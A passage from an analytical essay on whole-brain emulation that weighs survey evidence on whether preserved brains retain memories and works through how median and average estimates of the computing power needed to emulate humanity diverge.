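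There is also evidence that the simplest map of synapses leaves out information about the connections. When researchers cool mature neurons from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, many of the small spines that carry synapses disappear, then return in the same places when the cells warm up. People can keep their memories through deep cooling during surgery, so the brain may hold some record of the connections besides the spines. This is a reason to scan more than the spines, but it doesn't show that a program must simulate the record at every time step.

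A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT makes a stronger claim about scanning. In his view, a map of the connections leaves out too much for anyone to build a working simulation from it. He proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. These data would help set the model's parameters but would not necessarily increase the number of operations per second.

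The survey's respondents were divided about how much a preserved brain could reveal. They gave a median probability of 41 percent that a brain fixed with chemicals and then stored at low temperature, under ideal conditions, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. However, their answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie, one of the survey's authors, suggests that the sceptics mainly think a static structure is insufficient without recordings of the living brain. McKenzie disagrees with them, and discloses working for an organisation that preserves brains.

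Respondents gave a median probability of 40 percent that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour from a preserved brain alone, and 62 percent with earlier recordings from the same animal. The question about recordings assumed a map at or below whatever scale matters for memory, so the remaining doubt can't be about whether the map is fine enough. A more detailed simulation might not remove that doubt.

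These figures are only a rough guide to opinion, because just 12.1 percent of the memory specialists and 7.3 percent of the other neuroscientists responded. The invitation did not mention emulation, which should have limited the bias towards people who already believed in it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on whether memories could be decoded, but only 33 specialists took part, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Carlsmith thinks the way he found experts to interview may also have introduced bias, by favouring people sympathetic to low estimates.

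A much larger survey, *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026), found less confidence that emulation will happen. It received usable answers from 2,657 neuroscientists, though only about 1.4 percent of those who received the invitation responded. 22 percent agreed that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device.

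Navarro-Peña and colleagues contrast this share of people who expect uploading to be achieved with the 62 percent in the earlier survey, but the 62 percent is the median probability that emulation is possible in theory, given excellent data. Someone who put that probability at 62 percent could reasonably disagree that uploading will ever happen.

In the same survey, 35 percent agreed that a human being is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out. That disagreement matters for whether an emulation would have a mind, but it hardly affects the FLOP/s needed to reproduce a brain's behaviour. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a sufficiently detailed simulation could not behave indistinguishably from the original brain. If they are right, some level of detail is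 enough, but their argument doesn't establish which one.

### Median and average totals

Someone who is unsure about the level could combine the possibilities into one number, but the result would depend almost entirely on how they combined them. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain has a 60 percent chance of needing 10^15 FLOP/s, a 30 percent chance of needing 10^18 and a 10 percent chance of needing 10^25.

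| FLOP/s, one brain | Probability | FLOP/s, humanity | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 60% | 8.3×10^24 | 5.0×10^24 |
| 10^18 | 30% | 8.3×10^27 | 2.5×10^27 |
| 10^25 | 10% | 8.3×10^34 | 8.3×10^33 |

The median total is the lowest figure, 8.3×10^24 FLOP/s, because that figure has more than half the probability. The average is 8.3×10^33 FLOP/s, a billion times the median, and more than 99.9999 percent of it comes from the level that needs the most computing power. Cutting that level's probability from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the average tenfold, to 100 million times the median.

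At today's efficiency, the median total would take 42 percent of the world's energy use, and the average would take about 49,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A computer sized for the average would be a billion times too large if 10^15 is correct, a million times too large if 10^18 is correct, and ten times too small if 10^25 is correct.

Everyone presumably needs the same level, so the total is one of the three figures in the table. The average would be a good prediction if the 60, 30 and 10 percent chances applied to each person's brain independently. About 830 million of the 8.3 billion people would then need the model that takes the most computing power, and the total would almost certainly be close to 8.3×10^33.

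Sandberg's distribution gives an even stranger average. With the bell curve described above, the median is level 5, or 8.3×10^31 FLOP/s for humanity, but the average is about 2.8×10^47 FLOP/s. Nearly all of that average comes from the three-in-a-million chance of level 10. Nobody can judge such a small probability accurately, so the average has little meaning. Carlsmith's probabilities don't determine an average, because they don't specify how far above 10^21 FLOP/s the requirement might be.

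Shiller found a similar pattern in forecasts of the number of digital minds. In the median case, most are virtual friends, assistants and game characters. The expected number depends more on participants in simulations and replacements for office workers, because in a few unlikely scenarios there are extremely many of them.

Averaging the number of people a given computer could run, instead of the computing power they need, reverses the result. With the same illustrative probabilities, a computer with 8.3×10^24 FLOP/s has a 60 percent chance of being able to run all 8.3 billion people, a 30 percent chance of being able to run 8.3 million, and a 10 percent chance of being too small for even one. The average is 5 billion people, almost all of it from the case with the lowest computing requirement. Dividing the computer's power by that average gives less than 2×10^15 FLOP/s per person, while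 averaging the requirement directly gives 10^24.
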